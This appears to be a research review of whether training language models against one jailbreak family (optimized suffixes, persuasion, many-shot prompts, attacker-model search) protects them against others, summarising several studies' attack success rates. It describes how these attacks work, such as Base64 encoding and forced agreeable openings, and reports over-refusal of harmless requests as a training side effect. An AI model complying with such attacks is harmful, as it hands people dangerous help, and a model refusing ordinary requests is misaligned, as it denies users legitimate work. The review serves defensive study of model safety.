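# Does training a language model against one kind of jailbreak protect it against others?

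## Jailbreak families and what it means for a patch to carry over

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone commit a crime. Developers therefore train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, and developers have responded by training newer versions to refuse the prompts that worked on earlier ones.

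A developer can only train a model on attacks that somebody has already found. If that training also protects the model against other kinds of attack, a developer who trains on enough known jailbreaks may get ahead of the people inventing new ones. Otherwise, every new trick works until someone notices it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards added after a model's initial training "may not generalise across all inputs", but this warning leaves open how far they generalise and to which inputs.

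### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training in its simplest form is fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the refusals become likely. A model that saw nothing else would drift towards refusing everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the whole objective as a weighted sum:

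total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

The loss grows as the desired answer becomes less likely, and α lies between 0 and 1. Raising α makes the model harder to jailbreak but less reliable on ordinary tasks. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes its own answers, and a rule-based check rewards the harmless ones.

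Adversarial training replaces the fixed list of requests with attacks generated against the model itself. In *HarmBench*, for example, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step they drew eight, briefly optimized them against the current model, and updated the model on the results. The update combined three losses, which lowered the probability of the target harmful answer, raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and kept the model useful in ordinary conversations. Every 50 updates they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Refreshing the attacks matters because a model can learn to resist a fixed list of strings and still be vulnerable to new attacks optimized against its updated weights.

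### The attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way. Seven families account for most of the experiments.

A suffix attack adds a string to the end of a request to make the model more likely to comply. An automated search finds the string, which is usually gibberish to a human reader. The standard method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which changes the string piece by piece and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GCG needs access to the weights and is slow. Mazeika and colleagues report that it takes 20 minutes for a single prompt against a small model.

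A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, so the dialogues make the model more likely to comply.

Persuasion attacks leave the request readable and argue for it, for example by citing an authority, claiming an emergency or appealing to sympathy. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, condenses a list of forty persuasion techniques from earlier research into six groups.

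Rephrasing changes a request's wording but keeps its intent, using synonyms or a different sentence structure. Encoding hides the wording in a cipher, a format such as Base64, or a language that is rare in safety training. It works only if the model can decode the request.

In attacker-model search, a second language model writes a version of the request, reads the target's reply, and rewrites the request until one version succeeds. The usual examples are PAIR, which refines its attempts one after another, and TAP, which explores a branching tree of them. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation that starts innocently and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps, so that no single message looks alarming.

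Older studies also lean heavily on role play, in which the attacker asks the model to speak as a character without scruples.

### Measuring whether protection carries over

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

Suppose a developer has 200 harmful requests and wraps each in a many-shot prompt. The model gives a harmful answer to 120 of them, an attack success rate of 60%. The developer then trains the model on suffix attacks alone and tries the many-shot prompts again. This time 90 succeed, or 45%. The relative reduction is the drop divided by the starting rate, which is 15 points out of 60, or 25%. Because the training included no many-shot prompts, they are a held-out family, and the drop in their success rate is cross-family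 transfer. The success rate of the suffix attacks falls from 50% to 5%, a relative reduction of 90%. The developer also asks the model 100 harmless questions, some of which sound risky. The model refused 4 of them before the training and refuses 10 after, so its over-refusal rate rises from 4% to 10%.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates over-refusal with two requests. A model should decline to explain how to shoot someone, but it should suggest where to shoot a good photo. Researchers usually measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests like the second. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of models, names XSTest and OR-Bench as the benchmarks built for this.

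"Transfer" has another meaning in the same literature that is easy to confuse with this one. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker who cannot see a model's weights may build a prompt on a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the target. Cross-family transfer instead means that a model's protection against one kind of attack carries over to another kind.

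Errors in judging which attacks succeeded can also distort attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that the expected measured rate is the true rate times the judge's hit rate on real successes, plus the share of failures times the judge's false-alarm rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it scores one at 46% and the other at 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Training could similarly change a model's measured rate without changing its true rate, if it changes how the model words its answers. Judges also differ in accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues found that a method based mainly on spotting refusals agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier they trained for the job.

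### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways that safety training fails, and later taxonomies build on this explanation.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. The second is mismatched generalization. A model's initial training is far broader than its safety training, so it has abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse.

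Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own safety tests and labelled every answer by hand as compliant, refusing or unclear. When they made the requests without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none.

The best evidence for the competing-objectives account is a pair of ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether it mattered. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. Rules that forbade the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none. With only 32 requests, these gaps are five and eight cases, so their exact sizes mean little, but the attacks do seem to depend on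 the ingredient that the account identifies.

The test of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Requests in Base64 obtained harmful answers 34% of the time from GPT-4 and 38% from Claude. These models were vulnerable because they could read Base64 but their safety training did not cover it. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers only 3% of the time, and 91% of its answers were unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. Combinations of simple tricks worked best, and one succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model.

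The two failure modes have different implications for whether a patch carries over. If the problem is mismatched generalization, training on encoded requests extends safety training to somewhat more inputs, and the patch's value depends on how far protection spreads beyond the training examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training overfits to the patterns in its limited data, and tests this by combining techniques that a model resists individually. If the problem is competing objectives, a patch that gives safety more weight should help against every attack that exploits the conflict, including attacks not yet invented. Wei and colleagues were pessimistic here too, because they thought the conflict came from the training objective itself, so more data and larger models would not remove it.

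Wei and colleagues also had evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Base64 still worked on Claude, and so did a method that splits up sensitive words, which succeeded on 59% of requests. They concluded that targeted training is insufficient. But this is weaker evidence than it looks that each family needs its own patch, because they could only infer what Anthropic had trained on, and some attacks that have little to do with role play also failed every time on Claude. One of these, asking for an encyclopedia article on the harmful subject, worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4. Settling the matter requires training one model on a known family and measuring how well attacks from other families work on it before and after.

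### Three hypotheses

We write r(A→B) for the relative reduction in the success of family B after training on family A. In the invented case above, r(suffix→suffix) is 90% and r(suffix→many-shot) is 25%.

Refusal training may teach a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, however they are presented. In that case, r(A→B) should be large for every B, and not much smaller than r(A→A). Or it may produce separate patches, in which case r(A→A) should be large and r(A→B) close to zero for every other B. *aiXamine* (2026), an audit of finished models, leans towards separate patches. It found a 47-point gap between categories in its jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points in its tests of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, and interprets over-refusal as a sign that models memorize familiar patterns of risk. But uneven results in a finished model could also reflect uneven training, so they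 don't distinguish very well between the two possibilities.

A third possibility is that r(A→B) is high when B resembles A and falls as the resemblance weakens. The invented figures rule out pure forms of the other two hypotheses, but they do not establish this one. Establishing it would require testing several held-out families and finding smaller reductions for those that resemble A less.

Some indirect evidence for fading comes from harmless requests. Xue and colleagues used a language model to remove the harm from requests in a training set but keep the rest, then paraphrased the results in three steps, each further from the original. A version of Meta's Llama 3 without safety training refused 2 to 4% of these. After refusal training with α at 0.2, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant. The training can clearly produce refusal that weakens with distance from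 the training examples, but whether protection against jailbreaks weakens in the same way is a separate question.

The fading hypothesis is weakest in its use of "distance", because someone who ranks the families by distance after seeing the results can make almost any pattern fit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), from earlier research on attacks against machine-learning models, defines distance without relying on how attacks look. Its guarantee covers only future attacks that are not "too different" from those in training. Two attacks count as close when models rank in roughly the same order of robustness against both. A string of gibberish and a polite paraphrase could be close in this sense. However, measuring this closeness requires having the future attack.

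### Where one family ends and another begins

Nobody can test these hypotheses without first deciding which attacks count as different, and that decision settles part of the answer.

Giarrusso and colleagues also have seven families, but they sort attacks by the mechanism each one exploits. Their encoding and obfuscation family contains ciphers, rephrasings and automatically discovered trigger strings such as suffixes, while many-shot prompts share another family with gradual multi-turn attacks. If a model trained against suffixes also resisted rephrasing, the patch would have carried over only within one family under their scheme. A researcher who puts suffixes and rephrasings in separate families would count the same result as cross-family transfer.

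Other papers divide jailbreaks differently. *TERM* (2026) also counts seven families, and puts GCG suffixes and AutoDAN, a method that optimizes readable text, in different ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains on three, one of which consists of plain harmful requests with no disguise. A defence trained only on plain requests rejects 96% of attacks on average, and under this division that counts as generalizing to unseen families. This is a real result, but it is better evidence of how far ordinary refusal training reaches than of whether one jailbreak patch covers another. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which trains filters that sit in front of a model, uses much finer divisions. It treats Morse code as an unfamiliar test for a filter that has seen two simple encodings.

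Real attacks can also belong to more than one family. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian model and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by family. The counts for the seven families add up to about 2,300, so some conversations had more than one label. Attacker-model search is especially hard to separate from the other families, because PAIR is a procedure for finding prompts, and the prompts it finds may well use persuasion or paraphrase. Testing a persuasion-trained model with PAIR therefore partly repeats the kind of attack it was trained on.

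A grid of results for every pair of trained and tested families helps a little, because readers can regroup the columns themselves. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports such a grid for image classifiers and five kinds of distortion. Training hard against one distortion, a kind of elastic warping, made the classifiers worse against all the others. So r(A→B) can be negative, which none of the three hypotheses allows for.

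### Two ways to be fooled by a success

Attack success on a held-out family can fall sharply because the model has begun to refuse too much. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus some 22,000 generic harmless examples. The attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests fell from 80% or more to between 0 and 1.4%, but the model also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the generic examples with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, refusals of the mathematics problems dropped to 1%, while attack success on the harmful sets rose only to between 2 and 8%.

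A low attack success rate means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the most informative test puts those requests in the same format as the attack. When Wei and colleagues put a harmless request inside the role-play prompts, Claude v1.3 refused it too, so the model may have learned to refuse the format more than the harmful content.

The other explanation is that the test attacks were weak. Peng and colleagues point out that in computer vision, existing attacks have often broken new defences once someone tuned them properly. Kang and colleagues showed how easily a comparison can mislead by deliberately choosing mismatched ranges of strength, which made two of their attacks look stronger than the full results warranted. Strength is even harder to match for persuasive text, which has no adjustable setting for it as image distortions do. When an attacker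 optimizes a suffix on the old weights and replays it on the new ones, the attack is being transferred from one model to another, so its failure shows little about what a fresh search would find.

The number of attempts also matters. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to criticize comparisons between attacks, but it applies equally to comparisons of a model before and after training. Suppose training cuts p from 5% to 1% on every request. With one attempt per request, the success rate falls by 80% in relative terms. With 392 attempts, the number used in one study they examined, it falls only from nearly 100% to 98%. They also tested a version of Llama 2, one of the safer models of its time, by repeating undisguised requests 50 times each with the randomness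 of the model's answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful.

Finally, an attack can fail because the model didn't understand it. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, Claude v1.3 gave harmful answers to 3% of them, refused only 6%, and gave unclear answers to the other 91%.

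## Experiments that train against optimized suffixes and test other attacks

Suffix attacks are convenient to train against because a search program can produce new ones for as long as the developer pays for computing time. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on GCG suffixes and no other kind of jailbreak, using the adversarial training described earlier, which they named R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They then tested the model against more than a dozen other attacks, so their results give r(suffix→B) for many different B.

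### How R2D2 works

R2D2 uses 500 batches of eight attack prompts, or 4,000 in all. Finding that many GCG prompts from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 1,300 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that trains language models. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs) because it reuses most of its prompts from earlier steps, and these need only a little more optimization.

The training method keeps a pool of 180 prompts. Each prompt x has a target t, the text that the attack is meant to make the model produce. When training draws a prompt, GCG runs for only five steps, changing x to lower −log p(t | x), where p(t | x) is the probability that the model answers x with t. The updated prompt then goes back into the pool, and GCG resumes from that version the next time the prompt is drawn.

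The three losses are:

away loss = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | x)

total loss = away loss + toward loss + fine-tuning loss

The away loss opposes GCG by lowering the probability of the target, which GCG tries to raise. The loss is about 2.3 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. Training on it therefore changes the model a lot while an attack is working and very little once the attack fails. The fine-tuning loss is computed on ordinary chatbot conversations.

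Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG from scratch against the trained model, and the search could no longer make the target likely, even with more steps. The training therefore did protect the model against the family of attacks it was trained on.

### What the training stopped

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model (Mistral 7B) with much the same training code. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 200 "standard" requests, meaning requests without a document or image. The last column shows Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, but without using GCG suffixes.

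| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 83.0 | 1.0 | 99% | 0.0 |
| GCG suffixes | 90.5 | 0.0 | 100% | 34.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 | 94% | 0.1 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 | 89% | 0.5 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 77.0 | 47.0 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Persuasion | 31.1 | 20.7 | 33% | 0.7 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 18% | 7.5 |
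| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 8% | 5.5 |

In stochastic few-shot, a language model writes new attack prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones.

Every attack became less successful, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness". They added that the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, and that developers may need to train on several attacks. The table fits this caveat better than the claim of broad robustness, because the success rates of PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request in readable language, fell by less than a fifth.

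R2D2 also had the third-lowest average attack success rate of the models in the study. That average overstates its robustness, because seven of the sixteen attacks search for strings of tokens (words or parts of words) in much the same way as GCG.

AutoDAN is the exception, since R2D2 stopped most of its prompts even though they are readable. A plausible reason is that AutoDAN, like GCG, optimizes its text to get an answer that begins by agreeing, and the away loss makes such answers unlikely. If so, training against one attack can protect against another whose prompts look very different if both optimize for the same goal.

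### The baseline problem

The problem with all these reductions is that they start from Zephyr, which its developers had not trained for safety. It complied with 83% of harmful requests when asked directly, so most of the successes in the Zephyr column are not jailbreaks in any useful sense. The human-written jailbreaks worked 83.4% of the time, which is no better than asking directly. PAIR and persuasion did worse, probably because rewriting a request sometimes loses the harmful part.

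R2D2 cut the success rate of direct requests to 1%. Once a model refuses plain requests, it will also refuse many clumsy disguises of them, and this alone could account for the 94% reduction in the success of human-written jailbreaks. The TAP result is more informative because TAP worked 76.5% of the time after the training, so it got around the refusals the model had learned.

Llama 2 Chat, which had ordinary refusal training, resisted human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN better than R2D2 did, and TAP succeeded against it only 5.5% of the time. R2D2 did better only against GCG. So a model can gain all the protection that seems to have transferred from suffixes, and a good deal that R2D2 lacks, without training on suffixes. This makes it hard to rule out that R2D2's transfer came from ordinary refusal training, but it does not prove it, since Llama 2 differs from Zephyr in its base model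 and in the amount and kind of its safety data.

R2D2's relative reductions also depend on the baseline. Mazeika and colleagues tested another model from the Mistral 7B line, which complied with 46% of direct requests. PAIR succeeded against it 61% of the time and TAP 78%. Compared with this model, R2D2's relative reductions shrink to 6% for PAIR and 2% for TAP.

Even after its training, R2D2 complied with many requests made without an attack. HarmBench has 100 "contextual" requests, which come with a passage of supporting text. When asked directly, Zephyr complied with 86% of these and R2D2 with 48%. GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training, succeeded against R2D2 on 21% of the contextual requests and none of the standard ones. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 3% of the contextual requests when asked directly and 58% under GCG.

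Mazeika and colleagues did not report a control in which the same base model was trained with the same losses on plain harmful requests, without suffixes. Any protection the suffix-trained model had beyond that control's would be due to the suffixes.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports a failed attempt to approximate adversarial training. The researchers thought that training on optimized suffixes would take too much computation, so they used harmful prompts written by people, paired with an apology and a refusal. These prompts made up 20% of the training when they fine-tuned the first version of Meta's LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. Suffix attacks succeeded 96% of the time with or without the harmful prompts. When the researchers applied the same mixture to a model that already followed instructions, the attacks succeeded 95% of the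 time.

The training barely worked, lowering the success rate of direct requests only from 95% to 94% in one version and to 89% in the other. The result is therefore weak evidence that protection against human-written prompts fails to transfer to suffixes.

The same researchers also tried to lower the probability of the harmful answers directly, but the model then responded to most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot". When they reduced the share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token instead. R2D2's away loss may have avoided this because it flattens out once the target is unlikely, whereas a loss that rewards a lower log-probability can keep decreasing without limit.

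### A second test of R2D2

*MixAT* (2025), a paper about another defence, retests R2D2 on 40 of the HarmBench requests. The results nearly reverse the earlier ones. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests and TAP on 15%, while persuasion succeeded on 65% and human-written jailbreaks on 45%.

Some of this difference probably comes from how the teams counted successes. Persuasion succeeded on 87.5% of requests to undefended Zephyr in the new test and 31.1% in the old one. A gap of about that size would appear if one team counted a request as a success when any of several attempts worked and the other averaged over the attempts. But a difference in counting can't explain why PAIR and TAP did so much worse.

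The choice of requests seems to matter a great deal. *MixAT* repeated the test with 40 requests from the harmful set of XSTest. PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of them against R2D2 and 90% against undefended Zephyr, while TAP succeeded on 62.5% and 80%. The relative reduction for PAIR is therefore 3% on these requests, compared with 92% on the earlier set.

Chance also affects these results, so a single PAIR score for a moderately robust model is weak evidence. With 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate, and attacker-model search varies from run to run. When the team ran PAIR three times against another defended version of Zephyr, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests.

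The finding on over-refusal is much firmer. R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests phrased like those in HarmBench, and 33.6% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. Undefended Zephyr answered 100% and 98.8%. Mazeika and colleagues had checked for side effects with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, but it did not reveal the over-refusal. R2D2 scored 6.0 on that test, and a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5.

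So some of R2D2's protection against other attacks comes merely from its tendency to refuse anything that sounds like its training requests. This would explain why it refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words, and why it complied in the original tests when TAP phrased harmful requests less alarmingly.

### Training on persuasion instead

Persuasion training might protect against suffixes even if suffix training protects poorly against persuasion. *MixAT* also tests this, as a baseline for its own method, by fine-tuning Zephyr without suffixes on persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests. The paraphrases draw on forty persuasion techniques. The table compares the fine-tuned model with R2D2 on the same 40 requests.

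| Attack success rate (%) | Undefended Zephyr | Trained on suffixes (R2D2) | Trained on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 85.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Persuasion | 87.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| None (direct request) | 85.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | 98.8 | 33.6 | 94.0 |

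Each kind of training almost eliminated the attacks it targeted but had much less effect on the other family. Training against suffix attacks reduced their success by 100% (r, as defined in the previous section) and the success of persuasion attacks by 26%. Training against persuasion attacks reduced their success by 97% and the success of suffix attacks by 35%. The model complied with 85% of direct requests before this training, so the baseline problem applies even to the smaller reductions.

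Training against persuasion attacks reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP by 85% and 94% in relative terms. The model still answered 94% of the harmless XSTest requests, so over-refusal explains little of the reduction. But the result may be only partly transfer between attack families, because PAIR and TAP use an attacker model to search for prompts, and that search overlaps heavily with persuasion.

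An attacker who could try every method in the table succeeded on 77.5% of requests against the suffix-trained model and the same share against the persuasion-trained model. Neither type of training alone gave much protection against people who can choose their attack.

*MixAT* trains models on persuasive prompts combined with small changes to the model's internal numbers. After this training, GCG still succeeded against Llama 3 8B on 22.5% of requests. Making GCG prompts a tenth of the training mix reduced that to 2.5%, but training time on one GPU rose from under two hours to almost thirteen. The result is encouraging, but developers can apply this fix only if they know which kind of attack their training lacks.

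### Attackers that learn

GCG and persuasion attacks follow fixed procedures. Another approach is to train a language model to write attack prompts, collect the best ones, and train the target to refuse them. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) compared several such attackers, and its results are effectively a grid of r(A→B) values.

Their attackers learned by reinforcement learning. An attacker wrote a prompt, the target answered, and the attacker's reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the answer was harmful. The basic version uses the REINFORCE algorithm. Another version uses PPO and adds a bonus for novel prompts. GFlowNet training teaches the attacker to produce many different successful prompts in proportion to their reward, whereas the other two methods tend to settle on the best one. Active Attacks also periodically trains the target to refuse every attack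 found so far, then restarts the attacker from scratch so that it has to find different prompts.

For each attacker, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on 1,024 of that attacker's prompts paired with refusals, then tested it against all the attackers. They reported the share of prompts the target resisted, averaged over four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). The table converts these averages into relative reductions in attack success.

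| Trained on prompts from | Tested on REINFORCE | Tested on PPO with novelty bonus | Tested on GFlowNet | Tested on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 100% | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 85% | 100% | 59% | 45% |
| GFlowNet | 93% | 80% | 98% | 68% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

This transfer appears far stronger than any between suffixes and persuasion, but the attackers differ mainly in the subject of their requests, not in how they disguise them. Judging by the examples in the paper, most of their prompts are undisguised questions that a lightly trained model will answer. REINFORCE generated requests for access to a secure network in almost the same words every time, while GFlowNet repeatedly generated questions about how to find out where somebody lives. The grid mostly shows that learning to refuse requests on one subject helps a model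 refuse requests on others, which is different from resisting a new kind of trick. The averages also hide wide variation, with a standard deviation across three training runs of more than 45 percentage points in some cells.

Transfer in the grid depends on direction, which the hypothesis of fading with distance does not predict. Resemblance is the same in both directions, so if it alone determined transfer, r(A→B) and r(B→A) should be similar. After training on GFlowNet prompts, the targets still gave harmful answers to an average of 28% of Active Attacks prompts. After training on Active Attacks prompts, they gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of GFlowNet prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a newer attacker. Its prompts still succeeded 22.53% of the time after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.03% of the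 time after training on the newer attacker's prompts.

The likely explanation is that the newer attackers generate most of the kinds of prompts that the older ones do, and others too. Training on the newer attackers' prompts therefore includes examples close to the older attacks, while training on the older attackers' prompts misses many of the newer ones. If this is right, protection against a new attack depends on how varied the training attacks are, as well as how similar the new attack is to them.

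Broad resistance is hard to maintain when the attacker and target train together. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems. The attacker can find a few styles that earn high rewards and stop exploring, so the target learns to resist only those. The target can also lose its resistance to earlier attacks as the attacker moves on to new ones.

They give both problems exact definitions. They sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each pairing of 12 kinds of harm with 10 styles of attack, and measure how evenly the attacker uses the cells:

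coverage = H(p) / log 120

Here p is the distribution of attacks over the cells and H is its entropy, a standard measure of spread. Coverage is 1 if the attacker uses all the cells equally and 0 if it uses only one. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among 12 cells has a coverage of about 0.52. The attacker has "collapsed" if coverage falls below a chosen threshold. Forgetting is how much the success of attacks that worked at an earlier time has risen since then, on average.

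*DACE* addresses this by giving the attacker extra reward for using neglected cells and by retraining the target on old attacks that may still work. It estimates the danger of each stored attack as (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), where s and f count the attack's successes and failures, and drops attacks whose estimate falls below 0.45. An attack that worked once and then failed once has an estimate of 0.5, so one lucky refusal does not remove it from the pool. Both counts shrink by 10% each round by default, because old results are weaker evidence about a target that has since changed. Yu and colleagues found that this method made targets more robust to attacks not used in training, without harming their general abilities.

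R2D2 guards against the same narrowing more crudely, by repeatedly replacing a fifth of its pool. This keeps the suffixes varied but adds no other kinds of attack.

### Whether larger models generalize better

Most of these experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If larger models generalize more broadly from the same examples, the weak transfer from suffixes to persuasion attacks may not hold for the models that people use now.

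*MixAT* repeated its persuasion training on larger models, and the results seem to show the opposite. In relative terms, the training reduced PAIR's success by 85% on Zephyr 7B, 67% on Llama 3 8B, 39% on Qwen2.5 14B and 5% on Qwen2.5 32B. The success of suffix attacks fell by 35% on Zephyr, barely changed on the 14B model, and rose slightly on Llama 3 8B and the 32B model.

However, training against persuasion attacks worked less well on the largest model. After the training, these attacks still succeeded on 35% of requests to the 32B model, compared with 2.5% for Zephyr. The team gave every model the same 300 training steps, which may have been too few for the largest one. Because the 32B model remained vulnerable to the attacks it was trained against, its results are weak evidence about whether such training protects against other kinds. The models also come from different companies and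 had different safety training, so they differ in more than size.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on prompts they had found by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the larger models were trained on the narrow GFlowNet prompts, attacks from the various attackers still succeeded 35% of the time on the 7B Qwen model, 38% on the 14B and 29% on the 32B. When they were trained on the broader Active Attacks prompts, the rate was between 2% and 3% on all three. There is no sign here that size makes up for narrow training data, but the paper doesn't give attack success rates on the larger models before training, so we can't compute relative reductions.

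Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) carried out the most systematic study of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters against GCG. To compare such different sizes fairly, they turned the models into classifiers, which do tasks such as telling spam from ordinary email. An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier change a correct answer. In each round of training, they added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

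They then changed the attack in controlled ways. BEAST also adds a suffix, but builds it one token at a time and keeps it closer to natural text. Protection against GCG carried over to BEAST at every model size, and larger models had no advantage. Training on a weaker attack helped less. When the team trained on random strings and tested with GCG, attack success on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained little. Yun and colleagues found the same asymmetry between narrow and broad attackers.

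Model size had the clearest effect when the optimized string was moved. When Howe and colleagues placed the string 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the very beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it, though they ran this test with only one random seed because of its cost.

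This is some of the better evidence that protection fades with distance from the training attack, because the researchers set the distance themselves and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of which attacks look alike. It also suggests that protection extends further in larger models. But the researchers tested only three positions, and a classifier that gives one label is very different from a chatbot that has to recognize harm in a conversation.

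GCG uses the same search and produces the same sort of gibberish whether the text goes at the beginning or the end of a prompt, and most taxonomies would group the two attacks together. If training against one can fail to protect against the other, then a model that resists one suffix attack may not resist other attacks in the same family, let alone persuasion.

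## Experiments that train against many-shot prompts

An attacker can strengthen a many-shot attack by adding more invented dialogues, up to the limit of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). Researchers can therefore train a model on short versions of the attack and test it on longer ones. The number of dialogues then measures how far a test attack is from the training examples, as the position of the string did for Howe and colleagues.

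### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack grows stronger in a regular way:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n dialogues)] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after reading n dialogues, and E is an average over many requests. The left-hand side is close to 0 when the harmful answer is almost certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. A value of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%.

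C determines how unlikely the answer is when the prompt is short, since the right-hand side equals C + K for a single dialogue. The exponent α determines how much adding dialogues helps the attacker, because doubling n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is a floor that the value approaches as the prompt gets longer. If K is 0, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, where C sets the line's height and α its steepness.

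Suppose K is 0 and the attack succeeds once the value falls to 2. The attacker then needs n = (C/2)^(1/α) dialogues. The figures below are invented to show how much n depends on which quantity the training changes.

| | C | α | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Training raises C | 6 | 0.25 | 81 |
| Training lowers α | 4 | 0.05 | 1,048,576 |

The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used average roughly 340 tokens per dialogue. At that rate, 81 dialogues take up about 28,000 tokens, which many models can read, and a million take up more than 300 million. So a patch that only raises C makes the attacker write a longer prompt, while one that lowers α enough makes the required prompt too long to use in practice. Raising K above 2 would stop the attack at any prompt length.

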